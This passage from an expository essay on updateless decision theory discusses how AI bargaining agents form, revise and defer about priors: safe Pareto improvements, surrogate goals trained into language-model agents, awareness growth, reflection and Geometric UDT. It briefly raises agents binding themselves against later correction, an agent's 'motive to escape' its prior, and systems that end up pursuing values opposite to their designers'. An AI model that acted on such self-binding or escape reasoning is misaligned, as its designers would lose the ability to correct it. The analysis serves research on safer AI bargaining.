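Clifton lists three ways for developers to coordinate. They could build a single agent together, agree on a set of agents that work well with one another, or agree only on how their agents will form shared credences and choose between possible settlements when the stakes are high. For the shared credences, Clifton suggests that developers agree on a measure of how well a credence fits the data both agents have seen, and have both agents adopt the credence that fits best. If Alice and Bob have the same records of 50 drivers, six of whom were committed to daring, a standard measure gives a credence of 0.12. Both then give way when dared, and each averages −0.5.

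This removes the incentive to misreport credences, but developers can still argue about which records to include. The records may contain little information about new kinds of opponent, just as the companies' research on human drivers did not cover Alice and Bob. Developers of updateless systems would have to build the procedure in from the start, because a system that already has 0.02 in its prior would treat the agreed figure as one more observation. Clifton leaves open how an agent should decide when to use the procedure.

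One commenter objected that developers who can coordinate this closely might as well release one agent. Another replied that developers may be able to agree on only a few things, far fewer than the situations their agents will face. There are also reasons to want many agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure.

### Improvements that leave beliefs alone

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. It is attractive here because agents can benefit without agreeing on a prior or on what is fair.

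*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit computer programs that can read one another's code. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they pick different slots, they don't meet and both get 0. An assistant that thinks its counterpart will probably yield to a flat demand does best by insisting on its favorite slot. If both believe this about each other, both insist and get 0.

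DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step:

1. Each program checks whether the other is also willing to renegotiate.
2. If so, it works out what their original demands would lead to.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, they carry it out.
4. Otherwise, each sticks to its original program.

They prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players always weakly prefer programs that guarantee them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that lowest payoff is 1. For Alice and Bob it is −1, the payoff for giving way. If pulling over and waiting also gives each of them −1, they could both do that instead of crashing, which gives each of them −10.

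But making a clash less harmful also makes daring more tempting. If Alice loses only 1 in a clash, always daring is worth −*p*, which is better than −1 unless she is certain her opponent is committed. A system with a credence of 0.12, which used to give way, would now dare, and its counterpart would be worse off for having agreed to renegotiate. DiGiovanni expects parties to join only if joining doesn't raise the other side's demands. One condition is that an agent demand the same whether or not its counterpart joins. An agent could meet this condition and still demand 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to join, when it would have demanded 50% if it had known its counterpart wouldn't. DiGiovanni considers a stricter condition that rules this out, but is unsure whether it is necessary.

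Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an outsider. Two players commit to the best joint outcome whatever happens, play a symbolic version of their game, and then settle up so that each ends with the payoff the symbolic result would have given. The outsider pays them in advance for the right to any money they save by avoiding a bad outcome. With Alice's payoffs, the best joint outcome costs the pair 1 and a crash costs them 20, so the right is worth 19 if both dare. An outsider who was sure they would both dare might pay nearly 19. Split evenly, that leaves Alice and Bob with about −0.5 each, the same as tossing a coin. They don't have to agree about anything except the scheme, but the price must not change how they play.

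A developer can also redirect threats by giving its agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that the agent cares about as much as the real target. For example, Target's developer could make it care as much about Threatener burning money as about the original harm. Threatener could then threaten to burn money instead, and carrying out that threat would not harm the developer. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models such a goal in 101 scenarios. Simply instructing a model worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model detects the substitute threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to that in a separate prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The goal protects the developer only if Threatener believes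 the agent really has it.

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and then they face the original bargaining problem again. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made improvements available more often but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

The prior still matters even if systems can use safe Pareto improvements. The proof that players prefer to renegotiate assumes they are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. An updateless system whose prior gives enough probability to opponents who punish this willingness could refuse to renegotiate, and it would keep refusing even after years without meeting such an opponent.

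Early systems might also bind themselves in ways that rule out these schemes later, and DiGiovanni wants developers to prevent this. An updateless system could bind itself this way by accident. Alice's prior includes only drivers who foresee her policy and drivers who dare regardless of it. It doesn't include a driver who offers to renegotiate, so if Bob made that offer, her prior would give her no reason to accept.

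## Can the prior be revised when the system thinks of something its designers missed?

Alice's designers never thought of a driver like Bob, who offers to pull over and wait, so they gave him no credence rather than too little. Whether Alice can add him now depends on how she treats possibilities that are new to her.

### Learning a fact and having a new thought

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, distinguishes ruling out a possibility from becoming aware of a new one. In the paper's example, you are unsure of your friend Jan's politics, and your credences are 3/12 that she is a liberal, 2/12 that she is a centrist and 7/12 that she is a conservative. If you learn that she isn't a conservative, conditioning raises the other two credences to 3/5 and 2/5. If you instead learn nothing about Jan but acquire the concept of a leftist, you have a fourth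 possibility with no credence. Conditioning cannot supply one, because it only removes possibilities and rescales the credences of the rest.

Epistemologists use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a possibility you had missed. It can add a possibility to the old ones, as here, or split an old one, as when you discover that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals.

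For an updateless agent, a missing possibility can be worse than one with a low credence. Suppose Alice's prior contains only normal opponents and her policy is always to dare. She is then certain that every opponent will swerve. If an opponent dares, she has seen something she gave a credence of 0, and conditioning on it would require dividing by 0.

### Closed and open minds

Macé and colleagues compare several ways an updateless agent could respond when it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out.

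A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its plan. Its later self never undoes what its earlier self decided, but it still judges by a prior that omits the possibility. Sometimes the discovery means the plan can't be followed. If Alice's plan tells her to drive on and she discovers a rule that makes this impossible, she has to do something else, such as the nearest thing the rule allows.

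An open-minded agent revises its prior whenever it becomes aware of new possibilities. Its new prior consists of the credences it should have had at time 0 if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. In the version that Macé and colleagues call ex-ante optimal, the agent then follows the best policy by this new prior among those consistent with its past actions. For example, if Alice has thrown her steering wheel out of the window, she can no longer adopt a policy of swerving, however much she revises her prior.

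Revising the prior differs from updating it. An updateful Alice who always dares would conclude from an opponent's dare that he is certainly crazy. The open-minded Alice uses the dare only as a prompt to think of crazy drivers, and then asks how likely such drivers were before she saw the dare.

### Three histories

In Macé and colleagues' example, Alice has at first thought only of normal drivers. She plans always to dare, which is worth 0 under her prior. Then an opponent dares, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. Because her situation now depends on what she has thought of as well as what she has seen, her policy must specify what to do in each of three histories.

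| What Alice sees | Drivers she has thought of | Closed-minded policy | Open-minded policy if crazy drivers get more than 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent swerves | Normal | Dare | Dare |
| Opponent dares | Normal | Dare | Dare |
| Opponent dares | Normal and crazy | Dare | Swerve |

In the model, a dare always makes her think of crazy drivers, so she is never in the second history. Her original plan covered that history only because she could not yet imagine the third.

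Let *p* now be the credence that her rewritten prior gives to crazy drivers. The threshold is still 1/10, so in the third history she swerves if *p* is higher than that. Macé and colleagues choose *p* with a deliberately simple method, the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to every possibility on a list. That makes *p* 1/2 and daring worth −5, so she swerves. They find it slightly more realistic for her to consider what shapes other agents' reasoning, such as evolution. If that led her to set *p* at 0.02, she would drive on and crash, just as a closed-minded Alice would.

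### A dare meant to make her think

Normal opponents foresee Alice's whole policy, including what she will do once she has thought of crazy drivers. If she will swerve at that point, a normal opponent dares in order to make her think of crazy drivers. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 because the same opponent would have given way.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some opponent does best by making it aware of something, and the agent's new best policy earns less against that opponent than its old one, with both policies judged by the rewritten prior. They define an unexploitable open-minded agent, which revises its policy except where doing so would make it exploitable. In Chicken, this agent has to keep daring. If its rewritten prior gives crazy drivers a probability of 1/2, it expects −5 from daring and −1 from swerving. When that probability,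 *p*, is above 1/10, no policy is both best by the rewritten prior and unexploitable.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the alternative "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". The arithmetic supports them if the rewritten prior is sound. If Alice had thought of crazy drivers from the start and given them the same credence of 1/2, she would also have swerved when dared. Normal drivers would have dared her then too, so the provocation leaves her no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the start.

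That defense fails if an opponent can influence the probability a system gives a hypothesis as well as bring the hypothesis to mind. Suppose Alice uses the principle of indifference and divides normal drivers into ten kinds. Crazy drivers are an eleventh kind, so she gives them probability 1/11 and dares. If a rival then describes two more kinds of crazy driver, the three crazy kinds together get 3/13, or about 0.23, and she swerves, although he has shown her no evidence that any of them exist.

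Bob's offer is easier to handle. Suppose each driver loses 1.1 by pulling over, slightly more than by giving way. If Alice adds drivers like Bob to her prior and accepts their offers, she loses 1.1 with each of them instead of 10. A normal driver who foresees this would still rather give way and lose 1, so he has no reason to imitate Bob. Both open-minded versions of Alice accept Bob's offer. They disagree only when somebody who would otherwise have yielded can profit by changing Alice's mind.

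### When would an open-minded agent close its mind?

An ex-ante optimal agent may later prefer to lock in its current policy. Macé and colleagues think this would require at least one of three conditions. Staying open-minded might take too much computation. The agent might expect that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Or others might treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently, for instance because a closed-minded policy is easier to simulate and so works better as a commitment.

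The third condition gives Alice the strongest reason to close her mind when she is least aware of what she has missed. While she believes that all drivers are normal, she sees no downside to closing her mind, since always daring earns 0 against every driver she can imagine. Staying open exposes her to a driver who might sway her with a thought she can't yet name. If she suspected that her list of drivers was incomplete, she would have a reason to keep her mind open. Macé and colleagues note that a rigorous treatment would have to model what an agent believes about its own future beliefs, which their framework doesn't do.

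### Who supplies the rewritten prior?

Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide what its prior ought to have been. Designers could install principles for assigning credences to any list of possibilities, the system could use its own judgment, or a fixed rule could derive the new credences from the old ones.

Macé and colleagues find the first approach attractive, provided the principles can themselves change as the agent reflects. Besides indifference, they mention giving more weight to simple or natural hypotheses, and they concede that such principles will often be impossible to compute. By installing principles, designers keep some control over credences they could never have written down one by one. But they can't check the results for possibilities they have never considered, and the example of the reckless drivers shows how much a harmless-looking principle can depend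 on how someone lists the possibilities.

A system that judges for itself has a different problem, because it must work out what it should have believed before it saw the evidence it now has. Suppose Alice has read a thousand accident reports, 200 of them involving crazy drivers. It may seem obvious to her that she should have started with a prior of 0.20. If she adopts that figure because of the reports, she has updated on them, even if she claims only to have corrected an oversight. She also gives normal opponents a reason to forge reports.

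### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known fixed rule is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities and nothing else changes, its credences in the old ones keep the same ratios to one another. If Alice gave 0.6 to sober drivers and 0.4 to distracted ones, and now gives 0.2 to crazy drivers, her old credences shrink to 0.48 and 0.32. The rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility gets, so if her old list contained only normal drivers, any credence in crazy drivers would satisfy it.

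The rule also seems wrong in some cases. Pettigrew retells a counterexample by Anna Mahtani. You are staying with a friend, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You have a credence of 1/2 that it is your friend and 1/2 that it is the landlord, so you also have a credence of 1/2 that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. Your credences in "my friend" and "a tenant" were equal, so if they keep their ratio, you must have a credence of 0 that the singer is the second tenant.

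A narrower version of the rule avoids this by applying only to the most specific possibilities on the old list, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to it too. You start with credence 1/3 that Jan is a liberal, 1/3 that she is a centrist and 1/3 that she is a conservative, then discover that there are two kinds of liberal. With no information about how common these views are, you may reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4. You are now twice as confident that she is a liberal as that she is a conservative, though you were equally confident before. Pettigrew defends this change because you would have assigned these new credences had you known of all four positions at the outset. An open-minded agent rewrites its prior in the same way. The example is less persuasive to anyone who distrusts the principle of indifference.

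According to Macé and colleagues, Steele and Stefánsson object to reverse Bayesianism because a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, Alice might think her next opponent is equally likely to be local or from out of town. If it then occurs to her that racing clubs might send members to practice on her road, she could reasonably raise her credence that he is from out of town, but reverse Bayesianism rules this out.

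### What the arguments for conditioning support

Pettigrew looks for a better rule by taking six arguments for conditioning on evidence and applying them to awareness growth. All six support conditioning when the agent learns a fact, but they support three different norms when its awareness grows.

In two of the arguments, by Peter Brown and by Greaves and Wallace, the agent uses its prior to judge which plan for revising its credences is best. To do this, it must know what each plan would have it believe in each possible world. But the possibilities it has already considered don't specify which new thoughts it will have, and it cannot list those thoughts without already having had them. It therefore cannot compare the plans, and the arguments permit any new credences.

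Two more arguments, one descending from David Lewis and the other from Briggs and Pettigrew, rely on sure losses, in money or in accuracy. They require the agent's prior to be a weighted average of the credences it might later adopt. This rules out very little, because any change can be balanced by an opposite change in another case. Suppose your credence that Jan is on the left is 1/2. You may plan to drop to 5/12 for no good reason if you think of one new distinction, as long as you plan to rise to 7/12 if you think of another.

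The last two arguments, one of them by Dmitri Gallow, use the prior to choose the new credences directly. When a new thought splits an old possibility, they imply that the agent must leave all its old credences unchanged, so the credence that Jan is a liberal has to stay at 1/3. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. When the new thought lies outside the old list of possibilities, these arguments again allow any credences, because the prior doesn't cover all the possibilities.

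He concludes that a prior has authority over an agent only as long as the agent continues to see the world through it, and that thinking of new possibilities often makes the agent stop. No norm determines when the agent should stop. New possibilities usually affect only related beliefs. For example, thinking of leftists may unsettle your credences about Jan's politics, but not about the number of white rhinos.

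Missing a possibility can still make the old credences indefensible. If you gave 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, you would pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if the corresponding label is right. If one of the labels is right, you break even, but if Jan is a leftist, you lose £3. You can lose money but can't gain any, so you have a reason to revise your credences, though the bets don't show what the new ones should be.

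Pettigrew's conclusion suits a person better than an updateless system, whose designers want it to keep following its prior under pressure. If no norm determines when a new thought should make the system stop following its prior, the designers have to decide. Otherwise, opponents can find out by experiment which thoughts have that effect.

### Leaving room for the unknown

Designers could prepare for unknown possibilities by reserving some credence for "something I haven't thought of". Many philosophers reject such catch-all propositions because they think nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a claim without knowing what it covers. De Canson defends them in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, along with the orthodox view that an agent's credences should always cover every possibility.

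In de Canson's example, you have been given a wrapped book and have thought only of novels and poetry collections. If the person who gave it to you loves experimental writing, you have good reason to think it is probably neither. So you can know something about a catch-all, the possibility that covers whatever you haven't thought of, without knowing its contents. You can also be unsure what to think about possibilities you fully understand. When you later think of short stories, you split the catch-all into "short stories" and "something else still", and your credences in novels and poems need not change. On this account, awareness always grows by dividing old possibilities more finely.

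Reserving some of Alice's prior probability for drivers she hasn't imagined would limit how far new thoughts could move her. If she reserves 0.08, crazy drivers can get at most 0.08 when she thinks of them, and she keeps daring. If she reserves 0.15, she may swerve. But she has to guess how unimagined drivers would behave before she thinks of them. If she assumes they dare regardless of her policy, a reserve of 0.15 makes always daring worth −1.5, so from the start she swerves when dared. If she assumes they would yield, the reserve has no effect until she assigns it to specific drivers.

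The account explains how to describe awareness growth but not how much of the reserve each new possibility should get. It also doesn't help an agent that is certain its list is complete, as Alice is at the start of Macé and colleagues' example. De Canson regards this as an instance of the more general problem that real agents misjudge which claims are necessarily true. Designers can avoid such certainty by never letting the reserve be 0.

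### Can new ideas keep a system from the truth?

If an ordinary Bayesian's prior includes the true hypothesis, its forecasts will almost surely approach the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether this convergence still holds when an agent can add hypotheses along the way. They studied the open-minded Bayesians of Wenmackers and Romeijn, from whom Macé and colleagues took the term. They found that convergence is still guaranteed if the number of new hypotheses is finite, but can fail if false ones keep arriving.

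In their simplest example, adapted here to drivers, one driver in 20 is crazy, and the forecaster already has this hypothesis. Before each encounter, somebody proposes a new theory that the next driver is certain to be crazy, and the forecaster gives it a credence of 0.15. Most of these theories fail at once, but a new one always replaces them, so the forecast never falls below 0.15. If Alice relied on this forecast, she would always swerve, although the correct probability is 0.05.

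Even with a limited reserve, new hypotheses can dominate the forecast if they get credit for evidence that came before them. Suppose a fair coin is tossed ten times. The fair-coin hypothesis gave the resulting sequence a probability of 1/1,024, while a theory invented afterwards to match the sequence gives it a probability of 1. Even with a prior credence of only 0.001, the new theory ends up with a posterior credence slightly above 1/2. Theories invented later can match longer records, so they can dominate even if each gets a smaller share of the reserve than the one before.

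Sterkenburg and de Heide propose keeping the limited reserve and treating each new hypothesis as though it had predicted past data exactly as well as the forecaster did. The invented theory then starts at 0.001 and can rise only through its later predictions. They prove that, once somebody proposes the true hypothesis, the forecasts for the next outcome almost surely approach the true probabilities. They conjecture that the same holds for forecasts about the whole future.

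Alice's crazy-driver theory is also one she invents to explain the dare, so it fits the dare perfectly. Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule would give it no credit for that fit, and neither would an open-minded Alice, who asks how likely crazy drivers were before the dare. But the convergence proof applies to a forecaster who conditions on all later evidence. An updateless Alice cannot always act on that evidence, so even if her revised prior includes the true hypothesis and all the later evidence favors it, whether she swerves may not change.

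## Can the prior leave open which beliefs are right, for later reflection to settle?

Alice's designers may suspect that 0.02 is wrong without knowing the right figure. They could tell her to use whatever credence she reaches after further study. But if she uses her later credences for every decision, she is an updateful agent again, and her opponents will dare her. So the designers have to say which later beliefs count, and for which decisions.

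### Treating a later self as an expert

The reflection principle, which Demski's imaginary critic relied on, comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who proposed in 1984 that a rational person should treat her future self as an expert. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, states it as follows, where Cr₀ is the person's credence now and Cr₁ is her credence at some later time:

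Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

If Alice is sure that tomorrow she will have a credence of 0.20 that her opponent is crazy, she should have that credence today. If she thinks tomorrow's credence is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.20, today's should be the average, 0.11.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book. Suppose Alice thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow she will have credence 0.20 that the opponent is crazy, but conditional on that, her credence today is only 0.10. A gambler pays her 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the opponent is crazy, and she agrees to refund him if tomorrow's credence is anything but 0.20. He also bets her 5 cents, at even odds, that it won't be 0.20. If he wins the bet, he gets his refund and is 5 cents ahead. If he loses, he sells her an identical ticket for 20 cents. The tickets cancel out, and he is again 5 cents ahead.

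Briggs collects cases in which following the principle would be foolish. In one, you know you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. In another, an eloquent magician will tell you how a coin landed and leave you certain that he is right, though you are now only 90% sure he knows. If he guesses when he doesn't know, he has a 95% chance of being right overall, so the sensible credence today that his report will be true is 0.95. Briggs also imagines an agnostic who expects to become a believer by enrolling at a university whose professors are all voluntarists about belief, even though enrolling would be no evidence that God exists.

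Briggs keeps the principle but makes an exception for people who doubt that their later self will get true evidence and respond to it rationally. Breaking the principle for that reason shows self-doubt, which Briggs considers less serious than incoherence. Designers have similar reasons to doubt a system's later credences. Further training might change them as the drug does, a user might talk the system into changing them, or the system's standards of evidence might drift.

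The principle also fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose Alice wants to adopt whichever credences are the right ones to defer to, and she learns for certain that they are a set *P*. If *P* assigns a credence of only 0.8 to the claim that *P* is the right set, the principle requires her to be 80% sure of something she has just learned. Under one popular repair, she instead adopts *P*'s credences conditional on *P* being the right set. Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, object that this repair is too weak, because it lets a person defer to somebody while regarding them as an anti-expert.

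On their own account, you defer to someone when you prefer to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of your own. They prove this is equivalent to always expecting the other person's estimates to be more accurate than yours, and sum it up as "deferring opinions is deferring decisions".

### Why full deference gives up the bargain

Designers who don't know a digit of pi, but expect their machine to calculate it, should be glad to let the machine bet on it for them. If they have a credence of 0.5 in each side of a $10 bet at even odds, they expect to gain nothing by choosing a side themselves and $10 by letting the machine choose.

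The designers should not let the machine use the digit when Omega plays counterfactual mugging over that same digit. If the machine ranks policies by its own later credence, it refuses to pay, as the value learner that knew a million digits did. Deferring to the machine therefore loses the designers an expected $45, even though they are certain that it is right about the digit.

The designers can hold back here without violating the reflection principle. If they suppose that the machine will be certain the digit is odd, they are certain of it too. They can trust its opinion completely and still not want to rank their policies by it, because Omega's payment in one branch depends on what the machine would do in the other. The slogan of Dorst and colleagues fits decisions whose payoffs depend only on the chosen act and the state of the world.

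Whether the machine pays also depends on how much it has calculated. If a rough check gives it a credence of 0.9 that the digit is odd, it pays, because paying is worth 0.1 × $100 − 0.9 × $10 = $1. Once its credence passes 10/11, it refuses. With a prior that defers to its calculations, the machine therefore keeps the bargain only until it has calculated enough to be confident that the digit is odd.

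### Two candidates for the human prior

Deferring about everything is too much, so the designers might let the system defer only about which prior is right. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* arrives at this idea through the imaginary critic. The critic first suggests that an agent might update merely because adopting new beliefs takes less computing power than working out how every policy should respond to them. Demski thinks updatelessness is still the ideal on this view, and he offers a case meant to challenge that ideal.

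The designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, *P*₁ and *P*₂. They can't tell which one matches their beliefs, but the superintelligent system they are building will be able to. If *P*₁ is right, *P*₂ is so bad that even a system using an equal mixture of the two would cause a catastrophe. The critic concedes that the system should update on which prior is correct. Demski answers that people are also still working out which prior they endorse, so they shouldn't be wholly updateless either.

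Suppose the inhabitants of Lizard World reward updateful behavior by paying $1,000 to any system that would refuse Omega. *P*₁ gives Lizard World probability 0 and *P*₂ gives it 0.5, so an even mixture gives it 0.25. Under the mixture, refusing has an expected value of 0.25 × $1,000 = $250, and paying has an expected value of 0.75 × $45 = $33.75. The system therefore refuses, even after it has established that its makers hold *P*₁ and consider Lizard World absurd.

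The commenter cousin_it doubted that this case needed a new theory. He argued that an updateless system could find out which prior its makers hold and act on the answer, just as an updateless agent in the two-envelopes example runs the long computation and then opens the right envelope. Demski replied that this works only if neither hypothesis depends on what the system does in worlds where the other is true, a condition that fails in the case of the rainbows and puppies.

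Whether cousin_it or Demski is right about *P*₁ and *P*₂ depends on what the lizards reward. They may look only at what the system does on Earth when *P*₂ is the right prior, or at what it does there whichever prior is right.

| Policy | Lizards look only where *P*₂ is right | Lizards look everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay Omega | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| Always refuse | $250 | $250 |
| Find out, then pay if *P*₁ is right and refuse if *P*₂ is | $272.50 | $22.50 |

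In the middle column, finding out is the best policy, as cousin_it expected. In the last column, it is the worst, because paying Omega where *P*₁ is right forfeits the lizards' money. Cousin_it asked how such hypotheses could make sense, since the equivalent for the envelopes would be that the left one holds $100 even in the world where the right one does. Demski gave reasons to think some do, but added that his argument doesn't need them to. Broad priors contain a lot of nonsense, which he thinks is hard to rule out without learning.

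### Learning after a delay

One remedy is to update the prior on the evidence slowly. Let *P*ₙ be the original prior updated on the agent's first *n* observations. Under the rule Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent at time *t* picks the best policy according to *P*_f(t), where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without bound. The agent therefore updates on old observations while remaining updateless about recent ones.

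Demski applies the rule to the weekly mugging over a single coin toss, in which the agent pays $100 a week for the sake of a possible $10,000. Suppose the agent makes one observation a week, learns in the first week how the coin landed, and uses a prior that is ten weeks out of date. It pays $1,000 over ten weeks, then stops for good in the eleventh, when its prior includes the toss. If Omega instead tossed a new coin each week, the prior would never include the latest toss, and the agent would keep paying.

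Stopping is a serious mistake according to the original prior. Each week of paying is worth $4,950, and Demski assumes the agent discounts later weeks so that the total is finite. If it discounts by 1% a week, paying forever is worth $495,000 and paying for ten weeks is worth about $47,000. The agent therefore has a strong reason in the first week to bind itself to keep paying. Designers who want it to learn would have to prevent it from binding itself, or give it a prior under which such offers are rare.

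The delay also removes Lizard World from the calculation once the agent's prior includes enough evidence that it lives on Earth, and the agent then starts paying Omega for recent tosses. Alice benefits too, if her prior treats the share of crazy drivers as unknown. She can use her older records to correct her estimate of the share, but her present opponent's dare is too recent to change her policy, so normal opponents still give way. If her prior fixes the share at 0.02, no delay helps.

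The definition leaves open how long the delay should be. If *f*(*t*) = *t*, there is no delay and the agent is updateful. Demski wants the agent to learn slowly enough that it would come to pay if it faced a new coin each week. For a digit of pi, one commenter proposed that the natural time to stop is the day the agent would have worked out the digit if Omega had never come. Another would pay forever over a coin but never over a digit, because a universe with a different digit would contradict other things he knows. Demski finds paying more compelling for a very distant digit than for one near the start.

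Designers could instead leave the decision rule alone and look for a prior that meets Demski's criterion for learning, which he calls Learning-UDT. Every *P*ₙ must eventually recommend all the agent's decisions. This includes *P*₀, so the original prior must come to recommend what the updated ones recommend. Such an agent never has to overrule its prior, so it has no motive to escape. But Demski does not know whether anybody can construct a prior that is broad enough to learn about many kinds of decision problem, still pays Omega, and contains no harmful lizards. He thinks another researcher, Diffractor, has made some progress.

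### Bargaining between branches

Demski credits Diffractor and Scott Garrabrant with a different suggestion, to treat the branches as if they were negotiating. The designers do this by choosing a formula that stops one branch from gaining without limit at another's expense.

For example, suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will make five offers on a single coin toss. Each time the agent accepts, it loses $100 in the unlucky branch and gains $10,000 in the lucky one. Nash's bargaining solution picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. Demski assumes they would have $0, so the formula maximizes the product of their final wealth.

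| Offers accepted | Wealth in the lucky branch | Wealth in the unlucky branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent accepts two of the five offers. An ordinary updateless agent with even odds would accept all five, because each one adds $4,950 to its expected wealth.

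An agent that maximized expected wealth would accept exactly two offers only if it were indifferent between accepting and refusing. That requires odds of 1 to 100 on the lucky branch, a probability of about 0.01. Bargaining thus has the same effect as giving the lucky branch a probability of about 0.01, even though everybody believes it is 0.5. Demski himself notes that a fair coin might not get even weight.

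The answer also depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. If each branch would keep its $500, the unlucky branch can only lose by accepting, and the formula always gives refusal as the result. Demski, who calls the whole analysis a toy, admits that a branch with nothing to gain has no motive to bargain in a single mugging, so he has to imagine the payment as part of some larger deal.

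### *Geometric UDT*

In November 2025 Demski published an explicit algorithm, *Geometric UDT*. The designers divide the prior into hypotheses *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, and choose a fallback policy π₀, which is whatever an updateful agent would do. The system then picks the policy π that maximizes

Πᵢ [E(*u* | *H*ᵢ, π) − E(*u* | *H*ᵢ, π₀)],

which is the product, over all the hypotheses, of how much each gains compared with the fallback. Demski wants no hypothesis to do worse than it would if people had built an updateful system.

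The formula averages within a hypothesis and multiplies across hypotheses, so what the system is updateless about depends on how the designers divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying Omega gains $100 under one and loses $10 under the other, and the system refuses. If one hypothesis covers both sides of a fair coin, paying gains $45 on average, and the system pays. To make the system updateless about coins but updateful about which prior is right, designers would make *P*₁ and *P*₂ the hypotheses and keep the uncertainty about coins inside each one.

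In the rainbows and puppies example, if each hypothesis cares equally about both worlds, an ordinary updateless system makes rainbows everywhere, and people who love puppies get nothing. Let *s* be the total share of the two worlds given to rainbows, from 0 to 2. The rainbow hypothesis gets 100*s* and the puppy hypothesis gets 90(2 − *s*). The fallback makes whatever people turn out to value, so *s* is 1 and the hypotheses get 100 and 90. Any other *s* changes these results by 100(*s* − 1) and 90(1 − *s*), so one hypothesis gains and the other loses. The product of these changes is −9,000(*s* − 1)², which is highest at *s* = 1. By the algorithm's measure, then, the system can do no better than learn what people want and make it.

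Demski's formula needs a rule for ties, however. Making puppies for the people who love rainbows, and rainbows for the people who love puppies, also gives *s* = 1 and a product of 0. If people care only about their own world, this policy loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other, and the product of the two losses is +9,000, which beats the fallback. A commenter on the post pointed out this flaw in general terms and thought designers could easily assume it away. Designers would have to consider only policies that cause no loss under any hypothesis, and keep the fallback when no policy beats it.

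Bargaining changes the outcome only when there is something to trade. Suppose the rainbow world could hold rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 150, and the puppy world could hold puppies worth 90 or rainbows worth 150. If both hypotheses give the two worlds equal weight, swapping raises the rainbow hypothesis from 100 to 150 and the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 150, so the system swaps. If the puppy world is the real one, people who love puppies then live among rainbows in exchange for puppies in a world that doesn't exist. Someone who really cares equally about both worlds should be content with that. But if the designers merely failed to rule out such values, their system would learn what people want and then make the other thing.

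The number of hypotheses affects the bargain too. If two hypotheses share 100 units of gain, the product is highest when each gets 50. If the designers split the second into two versions that want the same thing, its gain counts twice, and the two versions together get about 67. Demski corrects for this by raising each gain to the power *P*(*H*ᵢ), the probability of the hypothesis. If the two versions share the original probability of 0.5, the division returns to 50–50. This doesn't favor improbable hypotheses when gains are smaller than 1, as the commenter worried it would. Measuring utility in smaller units makes every gain larger and multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

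A more serious defect appears when two hypotheses have exactly opposite utility functions. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so a policy that harms neither leaves both gains at 0. The product is then 0 even if the policy would benefit a hundred other hypotheses, and the formula ranks such a policy no higher than the fallback. Demski expects designers who use machine learning to run into this often, because their hypotheses may include the negative of every utility function. He suggests looking for a policy that suits a winning coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. Someone would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out.

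A single hypothesis that cannot gain causes the same trouble. If the lizards look only at what the system does where *P*₂ is right, the system could pay Omega where *P*₁ is right, which would gain $45 under *P*₁ and cost nothing under *P*₂. But the gain under *P*₂ is 0, so the product is 0, and a system that keeps the fallback in a tie refuses to pay. If the lizards look everywhere, paying costs $500 under *P*₂, and the system refuses again. The algorithm can't outbid Lizard World, because the fallback is updateful and the lizards want updateful behavior.

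*Geometric UDT* does protect people from having to make sacrifices for imaginary worlds. If the lizards instead paid $1,000 to any system that gave away $100 on Earth, the even mixture of *P*₁ and *P*₂ would recommend giving the money away. *Geometric UDT* would not, because doing so would leave the hypothesis that *P*₁ is right below its fallback.

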